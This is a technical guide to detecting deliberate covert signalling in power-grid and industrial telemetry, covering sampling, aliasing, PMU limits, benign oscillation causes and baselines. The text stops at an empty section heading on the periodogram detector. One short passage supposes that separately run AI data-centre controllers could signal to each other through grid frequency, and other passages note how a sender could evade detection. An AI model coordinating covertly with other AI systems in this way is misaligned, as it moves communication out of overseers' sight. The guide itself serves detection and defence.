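# Detecting deliberate modulation in infrastructure telemetry

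## What deliberate modulation is and how shared infrastructure can carry it

Deliberate modulation means varying a physical quantity, such as a generator's output or the pressure in a pipe, so that another party can read information from the changes. On an electric grid, for example, a power station can raise its output slightly for a minute and then lower it again. While the output is up, the grid has a little more power than its customers draw, so the frequency of the alternating current rises everywhere on the network. A controller at another plant, hundreds of kilometres away, already measures that frequency to run its own machines. If the people who programmed the controllers at both plants have agreed on what a rise means, the first plant can send information to the second without a data link.

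Grid operators have used this effect openly. How an analyst could notice unauthorized use is a harder question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

### Telemetry, control loops and coupling

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and status reports that field equipment sends to a control centre. Most of it travels through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a system that polls field devices, typically every few seconds. Power grids also have phasor measurement units (PMUs), which measure the magnitude and angle of voltage and current and report them tens of times a second with satellite-synchronised time stamps. In Britain, the transmission owners install the PMUs and the data go to the system operator, NESO, which has run a non-operational trial of a control scheme that would use the data to identify frequency events (NESO, 2024).

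A control loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target called the set-point, and acts to close the gap. So every loop already contains a sensor and an actuator, which is all that a receiver and a transmitter need. Two loops are physically coupled when an action by one changes something that the other measures. On a gas pipeline, a compressor that speeds up alters the pressure at the next station. On a grid the coupling runs through frequency, and engineers can write it down. Douglass, Heussen and colleagues (2015), in *System Frequency as Information Carrier in AC Power Systems*, use the standard relation, known as the swing equation:

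rate of change of frequency = (f₀ / 2H) × (ΔPg − ΔPl)

Here f₀ is the nominal frequency, H is the inertia of the rotating machines in seconds, and the term in brackets is the difference between the change in generated power and the change in load, each as a fraction of the system's size. For example, if 3 megawatts of load are switched on in a 30-gigawatt, 50 Hz grid with an inertia of 5 seconds, the difference is one ten-thousandth of the system's size, and frequency falls at half a millihertz per second until generators respond. With half the inertia, it would fall twice as fast. A given change in load is therefore easier to see in the frequency of grids that replace rotating machines with solar panels and batteries.

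Half a millihertz per second is small compared with the grid's ordinary frequency variation. Europhysics News (2025) describes sags and spikes in continental Europe on the hour in the morning and evening, including a total drop of 110 millihertz around 22:00. These result from the structure of the electricity market, and they recur at precise times but carry no message. The same article explains that one can speak of "the" grid frequency because the generators behave as tightly coupled oscillators that stay in step. They do so only approximately, and Douglass and colleagues point out that frequency differs from place to place over intervals from tens of cycles up to a few seconds. A distant receiver can ignore those differences, but an analyst needs them to locate where a disturbance began.

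### What a detector can get wrong

Any test for signalling has a false-alarm probability, which is the chance that it raises an alarm when nobody is signalling, and a detection probability, which is the chance that it raises one when somebody is. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the test miss more real signals.

In April 2012 the Danish island of Bornholm ran for a time without its power cable to Sweden. *Broadcast Communication by System Frequency Modulation* (Douglass, You and Heussen, 2012) analyses four days of the island's grid frequency at one-second intervals and finds a roughly normal distribution, with a mean of 50.002 Hz and a standard deviation of 41 millihertz. If the distribution were exactly normal, an alarm set to trigger more than three standard deviations from the mean would go off for about 0.3 per cent of readings with no sender present, or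 some 260 seconds a day. At five standard deviations, false alarms would fall to about one second in twenty days. If a sender shifted the frequency by one standard deviation, the three-deviation alarm would catch about 2.3 per cent of the seconds during the shift, and the five-deviation alarm about 0.003 per cent.

The usual remedy is to average, but on Bornholm averaging over ten minutes cut the standard deviation only from 41 millihertz to 35, because the island's frequency stayed off its nominal value for long stretches. Averaging does not remove such slow drift, and a slow signal would overlap with it. If each second's deviation had been independent of the last, the standard deviation would have fallen below 2 millihertz, and the sender's shift would have stood out clearly. An analyst who assumes independent noise will therefore claim far more sensitivity than the data support. A sender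 who could lower the detection probability to the false-alarm probability would escape the test altogether, and there are theoretical results on this possibility.

### Where the definition draws its lines

Deliberate modulation is variation that meets two conditions: someone chose it, and they chose it so that somebody else could read it. Four common things fail one of these conditions.

A control action is deliberate, but it is chosen for its effect on the process. Jahanshahi, Rashidi Golrouye and colleagues (2026) study data centres that would adjust the power of their graphics processors every two seconds to help regulate grid frequency. On a power meter, these adjustments could look much like a coded signal, but the grid benefits from the change in power itself.

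A fault doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody chose the variation. Worn or badly tuned equipment can drive a sustained oscillation for hours. Healthy equipment can do the same without its owners intending it. In *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) warn that the periodic rise and fall in load at data centres training AI models can induce sustained oscillations in the grid across a wide range of frequencies.

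A side channel is information that leaks from a system without anyone sending it. Christiansø, an island of about a hundred people near Bornholm, had one in the frequency of its power supply. Douglass and colleagues had installed devices there that assumed an average frequency of 50 Hz, and the devices did not work properly because the island's frequency was off 50 Hz for long periods. When the researchers split the record into two time periods, they found a distinct frequency distribution for each of two diesel generators. Anyone on the island with a good frequency meter could have worked out which generator was running.

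Finally, sabotage is deliberate and hostile, but the saboteur wants to cause damage. *Ripples in the Pond* (Götte, Katzir and Scheuermann, 2022) starts from a scenario in which an attacker takes over many household devices and modulates their power to destabilise the grid, which requires no accomplice to read the modulation.

One possible test for doubtful cases is therefore whether the variation would still serve its purpose if nobody measured it. The saboteur's variation would, and so would the data centre's regulation service, but a message would not. The test helps sort cases whose purpose is already known, but telemetry does not record purpose, and the same waveform can be a message in one case and serve a different purpose in another.

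Deliberate modulation also differs from a covert channel, although the two terms often appear together. *Covert channels in stochastic cyber‐physical systems* (Lucia and Youssef, 2021) defines a covert channel as one that is not intended to exist and that can be used to transfer information. The channel is a path that may go unused for decades, whereas modulation is the use of a path. Much modulation is authorised, meaning that the operators know of it and permit it.

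### Droop, inverters and other hard cases

A careless definition of deliberate modulation is most likely to fail on droop control. A generator with a droop governor raises its output as frequency falls and lowers it as frequency rises. Because load changes frequency, each governor's measurement contains information about load across the whole grid, and each governor's response changes the frequency that all the others measure. The grid's stability depends on this continual exchange of information between machines that share no data link.

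Droop is still a control action. A fixed rule sets the generator's output from the measured frequency, and engineers chose that rule to halt a fall in frequency. The rule would work whether or not any other machine took a reading. It also makes detection easier, because an analyst can predict much of a generator's output from the frequency alone. The rest of the output is the part that deserves attention.

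The operators of the continental European grid sometimes move the frequency set-point to 49.99 or 50.01 Hz for up to 24 hours, because clocks that count the cycles of the supply have drifted from true time. This too is control, since the offset corrects the clocks by making them run faster or slower. Someone who did not know the practice might still mistake it for a symbol, because the operators choose to apply the ten-millihertz offset and can hold it for a day.

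In a small isolated grid where a battery inverter supplies the frequency reference, the inverter's software sets the frequency directly, rather than the swing equation determining it. Some of these inverters raise the frequency when the batteries are full and generation exceeds load. Solar plants on the same network then cut their output, because grid codes written for large systems require them to do so above a critical value such as 50.2 Hz. By the definition used here, this is authorised deliberate modulation, because the higher frequency does not itself remove the surplus, and the solar inverters have to measure the frequency and act on it. It could also be called control, since its purpose is to reduce solar output. Douglass and colleagues add that battery controllers also use frequency to indicate their state of charge, which is closer still to an ordinary message.

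The Christiansø accident led the same researchers to propose using grid frequency deliberately as a signal. An operator would change the frequency by moving its generators' set-points, and loads would recognise the new level and adjust their consumption. Using Bornholm's figures, they judged four distinct levels feasible within the frequency limits for large European grids, and eight within the looser limits for small islands. A higher frequency had to mean more consumption, or the loads' response would work against the stability of the grid. A signal under that constraint is hard for an analyst to identify because it looks like sensible operation, and the same change in frequency may be intended both to send a message and to control the grid.

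### Authorised signals in practice

Signalling over power lines is old. Matthew Squair, an engineer who worked for an Australian county council in the 1980s, recalled in a mailing-list post that the council sent signals down the line to switch domestic water heaters on and off, and that "interesting things used to happen" when lightning struck (Squair (2016), in *Data across the UK National Grid*).

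Engineers call the practice ripple control. Götte's slides from ACSAC, the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference, describe the classic tones as roughly 300 Hz, carrying ten symbols a second over about 50 kilometres. Such a tone is added to the supply and does not change the grid frequency, so a frequency record would not show it. The tone easily fits the definition, since it heats no water itself and works only because a relay in each house recognises it.

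A British trial sent coded messages by changing the frequency of the national grid. Reactive Technologies ran it with National Grid, then the system operator, and the energy firm SSE. The testing lasted nearly two years and ended in March 2016, with funding from the regulator Ofgem, according to Out-Law News. Energy Networks Association's *Project Samuel* records an expenditure of £620,400. Networks' *National Grid accurately measures system inertia in ‘world first’* (2017) reports that the partners varied the consumption of five 600-kilowatt resistive heaters in a coded pattern, which 30 frequency monitors around the country detected. The heaters drew only 3 megawatts in total, so a sender does not need a power station. SSE (2016) counts 28 receivers and says that the messages arrived successfully. Neither account gives an error rate, and SSE was a participant, so the trial is better evidence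 that the method can work than of how reliable it is.

National Grid and Reactive Technologies later reused the equipment to measure the system's inertia, by altering the load and watching how the frequency responded. They gave up trying to measure regional differences in inertia because their equipment could not change the load enough. This use matters just as much for detection, although the variation was meant to reveal how the grid behaved rather than to send a message in the ordinary sense. Test injections of this kind count as authorised signals, and the equipment for them is becoming routine. A presentation published by NASPI (2022), the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative, describes GridSweep, an instrument that modulates a load at a precisely known frequency and phase so that several instruments can probe together.

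Götte and colleagues propose an emergency broadcast for when attackers have taken over smart meters and other household devices. A utility would modulate a large load, and with it the grid frequency, to send a "safety reset" that disables each device's network interfaces and restores its control functions. The channel needs no telephone or internet service, and it works as soon as power returns after a blackout. It is slow, however. According to the slides, each bit takes 7.5 seconds and a complete reset command about 15 minutes, which implies some 120 bits. The slides include no figure for the power of the load, so the 3 megawatts used in the British trial remain the more useful guide to scale. The evidence is also somewhat weaker than Britain's, because the researchers tested a prototype smart meter on simulated voltage waveforms and did not transmit over a live grid.

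Direct-current microgrids have no frequency to vary, but their voltage can carry a signal instead. *Power Talk* (2015) introduced the idea that the electronic converters feeding such a grid could exchange data through small changes in the shared voltage. *Secure and Resilient Low-Rate Connectivity for Smart Energy Applications through Power Talk* (2017) stresses that this needs no communication hardware beyond the converters. An inspector who lists every modem and radio on a site would therefore miss it. According to *Secure and Robust Authentication for DC MicroGrids based on Power Talk Communication* (2016), the main obstacle to this communication is that customers' loads change at random and also move the voltage. These random changes make the signal harder to detect as well.

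### Who might send without permission

Of the possible senders, compromised devices have the strongest evidence. *Threat Analysis of Steganographic and Covert Communication in Nuclear I&C Systems* (2020) describes attackers who already hide stolen data and malware control messages in innocent-looking communication, and treats the use of these methods in industrial automation as new. Lamshöft (2025), in *Information Hiding in Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports that targeted attacks on industrial control systems seem to be increasing. Herzberg and Kfir, in *The leaky actuator*, showed that corrupt devices can communicate through a physical process. Attackers are therefore known to hide communication in computer networks, but the evidence that it can be hidden in the physical plant comes from research demonstrations.

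Colluding firms are a second possibility. Competing generators might want to coordinate without leaving e-mails behind, and firms in Alberta's electricity market have been suspected of coding signals into their price offers. Those offers are data, however, and it is a hypothesis that firms would signal through their physical output instead.

Separately run AI controllers could also use a shared grid to signal to each other. National Grid has taken part in a trial of AI software that adjusts the power a data centre draws. Two such systems on one grid would each be able to shift its frequency slightly, and each could have a sensor to measure it. That would give them the opportunity to signal, but it is not evidence that any controller has done so or would have a reason to.

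### The order of work

An investigation starts with the record, because nobody can later recover what the instruments failed to capture. The analyst needs measurements fast enough to capture the suspected signalling and long enough to reveal slow codes, along with logs of every authorised signal. The next step is to establish normal variation, including hourly sags, drift and the usual behaviour of particular machines. A statistical test is of little use before then, because its false-alarm probability depends on what variation is normal. If a test raises an alarm, the analyst looks for the source, which is often a faulty controller or a load that someone can inspect in person. The analyst judges intent after that, when there is a particular machine to examine and an operator to question.

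NESO has planned a related task in much the same way. Its *Early Signs of Oscillations* describes a two-year project to build a database of events from historical data, develop a prototype warning system, and then test it on simulated and real data. The plan lists data sharing as one of the difficulties. Anyone looking for signals between plants will have the same difficulty, because the sender and receiver may belong to different companies, and the last step is to pool evidence that no single company holds in full.

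## Recording the data and learning what normal variation looks like

An analyst who suspects signalling usually has to work with measurements that an operator collected for another purpose. Settings chosen to show current values in a control room can erase a small oscillation or make it look like something else, so the analyst needs to know how each instrument takes its readings and what happens to them before they are archived.

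### Sampling rate, aliasing and record length

A record needs more than two readings per cycle to show an oscillation at its true frequency, so it can only capture frequencies below half the sampling rate. A SCADA system that polls every 4 seconds takes 0.25 readings a second, which limits its records to oscillations slower than 0.125 Hz, or one cycle every 8 seconds.

Faster oscillations still affect the readings, but they appear at a false, lower frequency. Engineers call this aliasing. The false frequency is the distance between the true frequency and the nearest whole multiple of the sampling rate:

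apparent frequency = |f − n × fₛ|

Here f is the true frequency, fₛ is the sampling rate, and n is the whole number that makes the result smallest.

Suppose a power plant's output oscillates at 0.249 Hz and SCADA polls it exactly every 4 seconds. The oscillation completes 0.249 × 4 = 0.996 of a cycle between polls, so each reading falls 0.004 of a cycle earlier in the cycle than the last. These shifts add up to one full cycle after 250 readings, or 1,000 seconds, so the output on the operator's screen seems to drift up and down with a period of nearly 17 minutes. The formula gives the same answer, since |0.249 − 0.25| is 0.001 Hz. A 20-megawatt oscillation appears as a 20-megawatt drift. At exactly 0.25 Hz, every reading would fall at the same point in the cycle, and the record would show a steady output.

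Oscillations this close to the polling rate occur in practice. Zhu (2022), in slides for the Electric Power Research Institute, describes an American power plant where turbine valves closed and opened about every four seconds in January 2019. An analyst with only four-second SCADA data could mistake the resulting drift for a slow code or for a plant following its load.

No later calculation can undo aliasing, because an oscillation at 0.249 Hz and a real drift at 0.001 Hz can produce identical readings. A second record with a different polling interval can separate them. At one reading every 5 seconds, the oscillation would appear at 0.049 Hz, with a period of about 20 seconds, while a real drift would keep its period of 1,000 seconds. Real polling is less regular than in this example. If the interval varies by up to a second, a reading can fall a quarter of a cycle away from its expected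 place, and the oscillation then looks like noise instead of a smooth drift.

A longer record lets an analyst separate frequencies that are closer together. As a rule, two frequencies must differ by at least 1/T hertz, where T is the length of the record in seconds. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC)'s *Interconnection Oscillation Analysis* (2019), a small generator in the Nevada area drove an oscillation at 0.395 Hz on the western North American grid in September 2015. Monitoring software misidentified it as one of the grid's natural modes, at 0.403 Hz. The software therefore indicated that the mode had very little damping, meaning that its swings would be slow to die away, although the mode had not changed. The two frequencies are 0.008 Hz apart, so separating them takes at least 125 seconds of data, and more in practice because a damped mode covers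 a range of frequencies.

A longer record narrows the estimate of an oscillation's frequency only if the oscillation lasts. If it stops after 90 seconds, the analyst can place its frequency only to within about 0.011 Hz, even with an archive of several years. Long archives matter more for recurring patterns, since a daily variation takes weeks to establish. They also need a lot of storage. *Practical Use of Synchrophasor Technology in New England* (Luo, Maslennikov and colleagues, 2020) reports that ISO New England, which operates the grid in six north-eastern states, planned 60 terabytes for three years of data from about 300 PMUs.

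### What instruments and archives do to the readings

Many field devices have a deadband, meaning they send a new value only after the quantity has moved by more than a set amount since the last report. With a deadband of 1 megawatt, a swing of 0.9 megawatts from peak to trough may produce no reports. Larger swings produce reports at irregular times, and an analyst who treats them as evenly spaced will calculate the wrong frequency.

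Archives then compress the readings they receive. A common method keeps only the points needed to redraw the curve within a set tolerance and joins them with straight lines. Variation smaller than the tolerance disappears, and the lines have corners that the plant never produced. Other archives keep averages, and a one-minute average of the 0.249 Hz oscillation retains only about 0.4 per cent of its amplitude. An operator looking for deliberate modulation should therefore keep uncompressed readings and record the deadband and tolerance of every channel.

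PMUs have a different limitation. A PMU calculates one magnitude and one angle for each short window of the voltage or current waveform. If an oscillation rises and falls within that window, much of it cancels out. Madhyastha, in *Power Oscillation Detection and the Impact of Phasor Measurement Techniques*, calculated that the reference design in the international PMU standard reports fast oscillations as much smaller than they are. The accuracy requirement he cites covers oscillations only up to 2 Hz or a tenth of the reporting rate, whichever is lower. A PMU that reports 30 times per second can in theory capture oscillations up to 15 Hz, half its reporting rate, but Maslennikov (2022), in *Online Oscillations Analysis at ISO New England*, puts the practical limit at 8 to 12 Hz because of the filters inside the instrument.

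The filters can also let false oscillations through. When Madhyastha added a 30 Hz component to a 60 Hz voltage, the reported magnitude rose and fell as if the grid were swinging. Reactive Technologies (2026) describes a weak grid where a disturbance spanning 1 to 500 Hz appeared in PMU data as an oscillation below 5 Hz. Madhyastha works for an instrument maker and Reactive Technologies sells grid measurement, so both have a commercial interest in the limits of ordinary PMUs, but sampling theory predicts this effect.

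A waveform recorder stores the voltage and current curves themselves, at hundreds or thousands of readings a second. In these records, an oscillation appears as a pair of frequencies on either side of the supply frequency. On a 60 Hz grid, an 18 Hz oscillation produces components at 42 and 78 Hz. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) mentions components at 49 and 71 Hz inside a Meta data centre, which an 11 Hz oscillation would produce. The same review, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports NERC's view that 30 or 60 readings a second are too few for the upper part of the range below the supply frequency, and that 120 or 240 would be more accurate.

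The analyst needs accurate time stamps to compare two sites. A one-second clock error shifts a 0.25 Hz oscillation by a quarter of a cycle, which can change which plant seems to move first. PMUs need far more accurate clocks, because a one-millisecond error shifts the measured phase angle of a 60 Hz signal by 21.6 degrees.

Finally, some readings are wrong. *Online Oscillation Management at ISO New England* (Maslennikov, Luo and colleagues, 2017) describes a false alarm caused by a stalled measurement. PMU software calculates power from the difference between the voltage angle and the current angle. If the grid runs at 60.02 Hz, both angles advance by 0.02 of a turn each second relative to a 60 Hz reference. When the current angle sticks, the difference grows at that rate, and the calculated power swings with a period of 50 seconds although the real power is steady. PMUs attach a status flag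 to their data, but many faults do not trigger it, according to *Online Oscillations Analysis at ISO New England* (Maslennikov, 2020). For the *Eastern Interconnection Wide-Area Oscillation Assessment and Study Report* (2023), Fan, Agrawal and colleagues had to discard 33 of the 177 instruments in a nationwide US set of PMU data because of poor data quality.

| | SCADA | PMU | Waveform recorder |
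|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rate | One reading every 1 to 4 seconds | 30 to 60 readings a second | Hundreds to thousands of readings a second |
| Highest useful frequency | 0.125 to 0.5 Hz | About 8 to 12 Hz at 30 readings a second | Up to half the sampling rate |
| Can show | Set-point changes, hourly deviations, slow movements shared by several sites | Natural modes, most faulty equipment, order of events at distant sites | Ripple-control tones, inverter and power-supply oscillations |
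| Cannot show | Fast oscillations at their true frequency; reliable phase between sites | Fast oscillations at full size; tones above its range | Quiet signals, if it records only after a fault triggers it |

SCADA is more useful than its sampling rate suggests if the analyst compares several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose a way to do this for data centres that share one training run. Their method removes the slow trend from each substation's power and takes the last 30 one-second readings. It then calculates what fraction of the total variation follows a single shared pattern. With N substations of equal variance and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the fraction is

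(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For three substations, it is one third when the loads are uncorrelated and rises to 0.8 when their correlation is 0.7. A conventional alarm checks each substation against its own limit, so it would miss three moderate swings that happen together.

On a simulated grid with three data centres, the method separated synchronised periods from normal ones by a wide margin. Real SCADA data would be a harder test because taking one reading a second would alias load swings faster than 0.5 Hz to lower frequencies. If the system polled every substation at the same instant, these false frequencies would still match and the comparison would work. With staggered polls, the phase would differ from site to site and much of the shared pattern could disappear.

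### Benign causes and their frequencies

Customers cause most of the ordinary variation. They switch loads on and off independently, so the total load fluctuates at every frequency and changes more over long periods than short ones. On a large grid, groups of generators in different regions can swing against each other, like weights joined by springs, and each pattern of swinging, or mode, has its own natural frequency. Fan and colleagues explain that random load changes constantly excite these modes, so the modes appear as permanent peaks in the power spectrum, which gives the variance at each frequency.

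NERC measured the main modes from recorded disturbances and found them at 0.16–0.22, 0.23–0.24 and 0.29–0.32 Hz in the eastern grid, at 0.24–0.27 and 0.37–0.42 Hz in the western grid, and at 0.62–0.73 Hz in Texas. Their average damping ratios were between about 9 and 16 per cent. At 10 per cent, a swing loses nearly half its size with each cycle, so a swing caused by a single disturbance is almost gone within five or six cycles. If a swing at a natural frequency stays the same size for several minutes, something is probably driving it.

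The driver is usually defective equipment. In November 2005 a control valve failed at a plant in Alberta, and the plant's output began to oscillate by 20 megawatts at 0.27 Hz. Because that frequency was close to a natural mode of the grid, the power flow between California and Oregon swung by 200 megawatts. In June 2016 a valve malfunction at the Grand Gulf nuclear station in Mississippi caused an oscillation near the same frequency, and NERC found 40-megawatt swings on a line between New York and New England, about 1,400 miles away. A large swing on one line is therefore poor evidence of a large cause nearby.

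Sensor faults can also start an oscillation. In the January 2019 case, a failed voltage connection gave the turbine controls a wrong reading, which made them repeatedly close and reopen the valves. Faults in the excitation system, which supplies the generator's magnetic field, can produce faster swings, such as one at 1.32 Hz that Maslennikov and colleagues traced to a single unit in June 2016. Some machines oscillate without any fault when they run in an unsuitable range. Hydroelectric units, for example, have a "rough zone" of output that operators try to pass through quickly.

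In process plants, a sticking valve can keep a control loop oscillating for as long as the loop runs. Friction holds the valve still while the controller gradually increases its command. When the force is large enough, the valve jumps past the position it should have reached. The error then changes sign, and the command builds up in the other direction until the valve jumps back. Engineers call this self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle. Its period depends on the friction and the controller's tuning, and can range from seconds to many minutes. The valve position looks much like a square wave, as a simple on-off code would. An analyst can often tell the two apart by putting the controller in manual, because a limit cycle stops when the command stops changing.

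Electricity markets produce the slowest regular pattern. According to ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, power plants follow hourly schedules and change their output in steps, whereas demand changes smoothly. If demand falls steadily by 6 gigawatts during an evening hour and generation is set to the hour's average, generation is 3 gigawatts too low at the start of the hour and 3 gigawatts too high at the end. If the next hour follows the same pattern, the balance changes by 6 gigawatts on the hour and frequency drops sharply. In the morning, when demand rises, the jump goes the other way. These deviations recur about once an hour (0.00028 Hz), and ENTSO-E says that they have become larger and more frequent. On 10 January 2019, one of them coincided with an error from a frozen measurement on four lines between Germany and Austria. Together, these two benign causes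 lowered the frequency to 49.8 Hz, which neither would have done alone and which was the largest deviation since 2006.

### Data centres that train AI models

AI training is the benign cause easiest to mistake for a message, because a computer controls the timing and the power can resemble a square wave. Thousands of processors calculate at high power, pause to exchange results, and begin the next step together. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives the length of a step as one to ten seconds, so the load swings at 0.1 to 1 Hz, a range that includes every natural mode in NERC's list.

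The shape is less certain than the frequency. In that paper's model, power drops to near idle while the processors exchange results, but Chaudhary and colleagues describe a short spike at the same stage. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) shows real traces with several shapes, including brief dips and sustained square pulses, and notes that power can also fluctuate at 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power phase. A search that uses only one template for training loads will therefore miss some of them, and those will look suspicious.

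The best field evidence comes from Dominion, a utility in Virginia. Cheerla reports that Dominion's engineers found power swings at about 0.40 Hz after an outage and first took them for a stability problem. A year of PMU data showed that the cause was the working cycle of data-centre computers. Dominion also recorded an oscillation at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that lasted about two hours. The owner of a data centre confirmed that its uninterruptible power supplies caused this oscillation, so the frequency was unrelated to the length of a training step.

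Direct measurements remain scarce. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz, but it had no public measurements of next-generation centres, so it modelled their loads. Even so, NERC issued a Level 3 alert on 4 May after observing significant oscillations from computational loads that left almost no time to respond, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

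Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, now limits these swings at the point where a facility connects. According to Cheerla, the cap is 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz and 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 Hz, and the utility checks compliance in bands 0.1 Hz wide. The cap protects the grid, but a facility can comply and still send a readable signal, since the British trial described earlier needed only 3 megawatts of heaters.

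Drift in the rhythm of a training load may help to identify it. In the model used by *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), each run has a basic step frequency, but the time per step drifts persistently. The resulting spread in frequency can be wider than the frequency resolution of the record. A longer record would then not sharpen the peak the way it would for an oscillation with a stable clock. An unstable rhythm therefore fits a training run, but it doesn't rule out a message. A job log from the data centre would be much stronger evidence, if the owner agrees to share it.

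### Authorised tests

Engineers also disturb the grid on purpose, to check equipment or measure how the system responds. They choose the frequency to suit the test, and a well-designed probing signal may look more like a code than anything else in the record does. The inertia measurements in Britain used equipment originally built to send messages.

Some tests produce oscillations that nobody planned. On 20 July 2017, a routine test at a New England power plant caused a 1.13 Hz oscillation. Maslennikov and colleagues call it unexpected, although the plant's staff knew they were running a test. Another oscillation in New England came from a test of a generator's automatic voltage regulator. An analyst therefore needs to know what work was under way at each plant as well as which signals the operators have approved.

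### How often operators detect oscillations

*Field Demonstration of Cloud-Based Oscillation Monitoring in the Eastern Interconnection* (Luo and Chen, 2026) lists 23 oscillations detected during a demonstration by ISO New England and PJM, which operates a large grid in the mid-Atlantic states and the Midwest. Their frequencies ranged from 0.10 to 2.63 Hz. The largest swing in each entry ranged from 2.1 to 24.7 megawatts, except for one entry given in reactive power. The median duration was five minutes, but one oscillation at 2.63 Hz continued on and off for 677 minutes.

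The system went live on 1 October 2025. *Cloud-Based Oscillation Monitoring* (Follum, 2026) gives 31 March 2026 as the planned end of the six-month demonstration. Luo and Chen presented the table two weeks after that date but did not date its entries. If the table covers the full six months, the system found about one oscillation every eight days.

The true number was probably higher, because the monitoring system's daily reports leave out oscillations below 2 megawatts and its detector is more likely to pick up those that appear at many places. In January, Follum also showed a recurring 7-megawatt oscillation at about 1.1 Hz, caused by a known problem at a power plant. The only entry near that frequency in the later table has a maximum of 2.2 megawatts, so the table may omit local or repeated cases.

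Three of the 23 entries are at 0.40 Hz. The data-centre cycle found by Dominion, whose grid is part of PJM, has the same frequency. Fan and colleagues also found that one of the eastern grid's natural modes was between 0.34 and 0.42 Hz most of the time. The table gives no causes, and frequency alone is not enough to distinguish the data-centre cycle from the natural mode.

An earlier version of the same system produced a higher count. *Eastern Interconnection Situational Awareness Monitoring System (ESAMS) Demonstration Project* (Eto, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) reports 67 forced oscillations between June 2021 and January 2022, or about one every four days. More than half were at two frequencies (26 at 0.72 Hz and 12 at 0.83 Hz), which suggests that a few sources caused much of the total. The later table has only one entry near each frequency, but the two systems did not receive data from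 the same places, so the drop does not prove that anyone repaired the equipment.

ISO New England's own alarms are far more numerous. Maslennikov reported in June 2020 that its automatic system had processed more than 1,200 alerts and alarms since September 2017, or a little over one a day. His 2022 slides repeat the figure, so it evidently still covers only the period to June 2020.

A single event can set off several of these alarms. ISO New England's *June 17, 2016 Oscillatory Event* (2017) records that the Grand Gulf oscillation alone set off multiple alarms, which Maslennikov and colleagues say came over 45 minutes. Luo and colleagues counted more than 1,000 oscillatory events in New England between 2012 and late 2020, or about 125 a year, while the alarm system produced some 430 alerts and alarms a year. If the rate of events was steady, that is roughly three or four alarms per event.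 But Maslennikov's slides also use the word "events" for the 1,200 alarms, so the two counts may not be as distinct as this comparison assumes.

Most of the events were small, between 5 and 10 megawatts from peak to trough, and only a few exceeded 100 megawatts. Maslennikov attributes almost all sustained oscillations in New England to generators. None of these sources reports signalling, but the researchers were looking for threats to the grid and had no reason to test for a message once they found a faulty machine.

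### Building the baseline

A single threshold for the whole year would be too strict at some times and too loose at others. In 21 months of PMU data, Fan and colleagues found that the frequency of the main natural modes followed a daily cycle as load and generation changed. Damping was higher between December 2016 and March 2017 than in the following spring, summer and autumn. The mode near 0.22 Hz showed no clear seasonal pattern, although its behaviour shifted over long periods. A baseline for each calendar month would have captured only part of this variation.

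The analyst should group the data by hour, season and operating state. Operating state means the conditions that change the grid's response, such as total load, the share of wind and solar power, and which large lines or machines are out of service. For each group, the analyst records the usual variance in several frequency bands, the frequency and damping of each natural mode, and the correlation between sites. At a single plant, it helps to subtract the expected droop response before calculating these values.

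Dividing the data by 24 hours, four seasons and three operating states produces 288 groups, and a year of data provides only about 30 hours for each. With the 30-minute windows that Fan and colleagues used to estimate the modes, each group would have about 60 separate windows. That is enough to estimate a typical value, but not a limit that normal data would cross only once in a thousand windows. The analyst can merge similar hours or fit one model to all the data. *A Data-Driven Exploration of the Impact of Renewable Energy on Inter-Area Oscillations* (2024) used quantile regression to fit one model to 12 months of mode estimates. This method estimates how a chosen percentile of a quantity changes with conditions such as system load. Since an alarm limit is itself a high percentile, the same method could set limits for operating states with little data.

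Normal variation has to be measured because theoretical values can be too low. In theory, unrelated loads at three substations should give a shared fraction of one third under the method of Chaudhary and colleagues. In practice, cooling cycles and common patterns of demand raise it, so Chaudhary and colleagues use the median of normal periods instead. Chance also raises it. With only 30 readings, two unrelated loads often show a correlation of about 0.2, and the largest shared pattern in the window will then exceed one third even if nothing connects the sites.

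More seriously, a baseline may already contain the signal. If a controller was sending messages throughout the year of recording, the analyst will mistake them for normal variation. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest calibrating before the data centres begin training. Similarly, the best reference period here is before the suspect controller was installed or received new software. The analyst should also keep old baselines and compare them with new ones, because a baseline updated every week will gradually absorb any signal that starts quietly and continues.

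Alarm settings require similar care. Zhang (2015) describes how ISO New England set its alert limits from statistics of the modes and warns that too many alerts can overwhelm operators. Maslennikov recommends raising the threshold for a known problem, such as a hydro unit in its rough zone, to avoid repeated alarms. This is sensible for a control room, but it means that nobody investigates oscillations within a certain range of frequencies and sizes. An analyst searching for signals should get the complete list of detections, including those the control room suppresses.

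### The register of authorised signals

Alongside the baseline, the operator needs a register of all known deliberate disturbances. Each entry should give the place, the start and end times, the frequency or waveform, the expected size, and the person who approved it. The register should include ripple-control tones, probing signals, clock corrections, and plant tests that are not meant to cause an oscillation. Known faults and large training runs are not authorised signals, but listing them separately in the same format saves a lot of work.

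Staff should enter the work in the register before it begins. An entry added after an alarm is not reliable evidence, because a person who had misused the controller could write one to explain the alarm. When an alarm occurs, the analyst compares its time, frequency and likely source with the register. All three have to match, since a test at one plant does not explain a swing at another, even if both happen in the same hour. In the July 2017 case, the plant under test had no PMU, and ISO New England's software could only narrow the search to a group of suspect plants. With a register entry for the test, the analyst would have known which plant to call first.

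## Finding periodic and coded variation in the spectrum

A steady oscillation can be too small to see in a plot of the measurements and still stand out in their power spectrum, because nearly all of its variance is at one frequency, while the variance from random load changes is spread over many. Messages are harder to find this way because they have to vary in ways that the receiver cannot predict, which spreads their variance over more frequencies.

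### The periodogram detector

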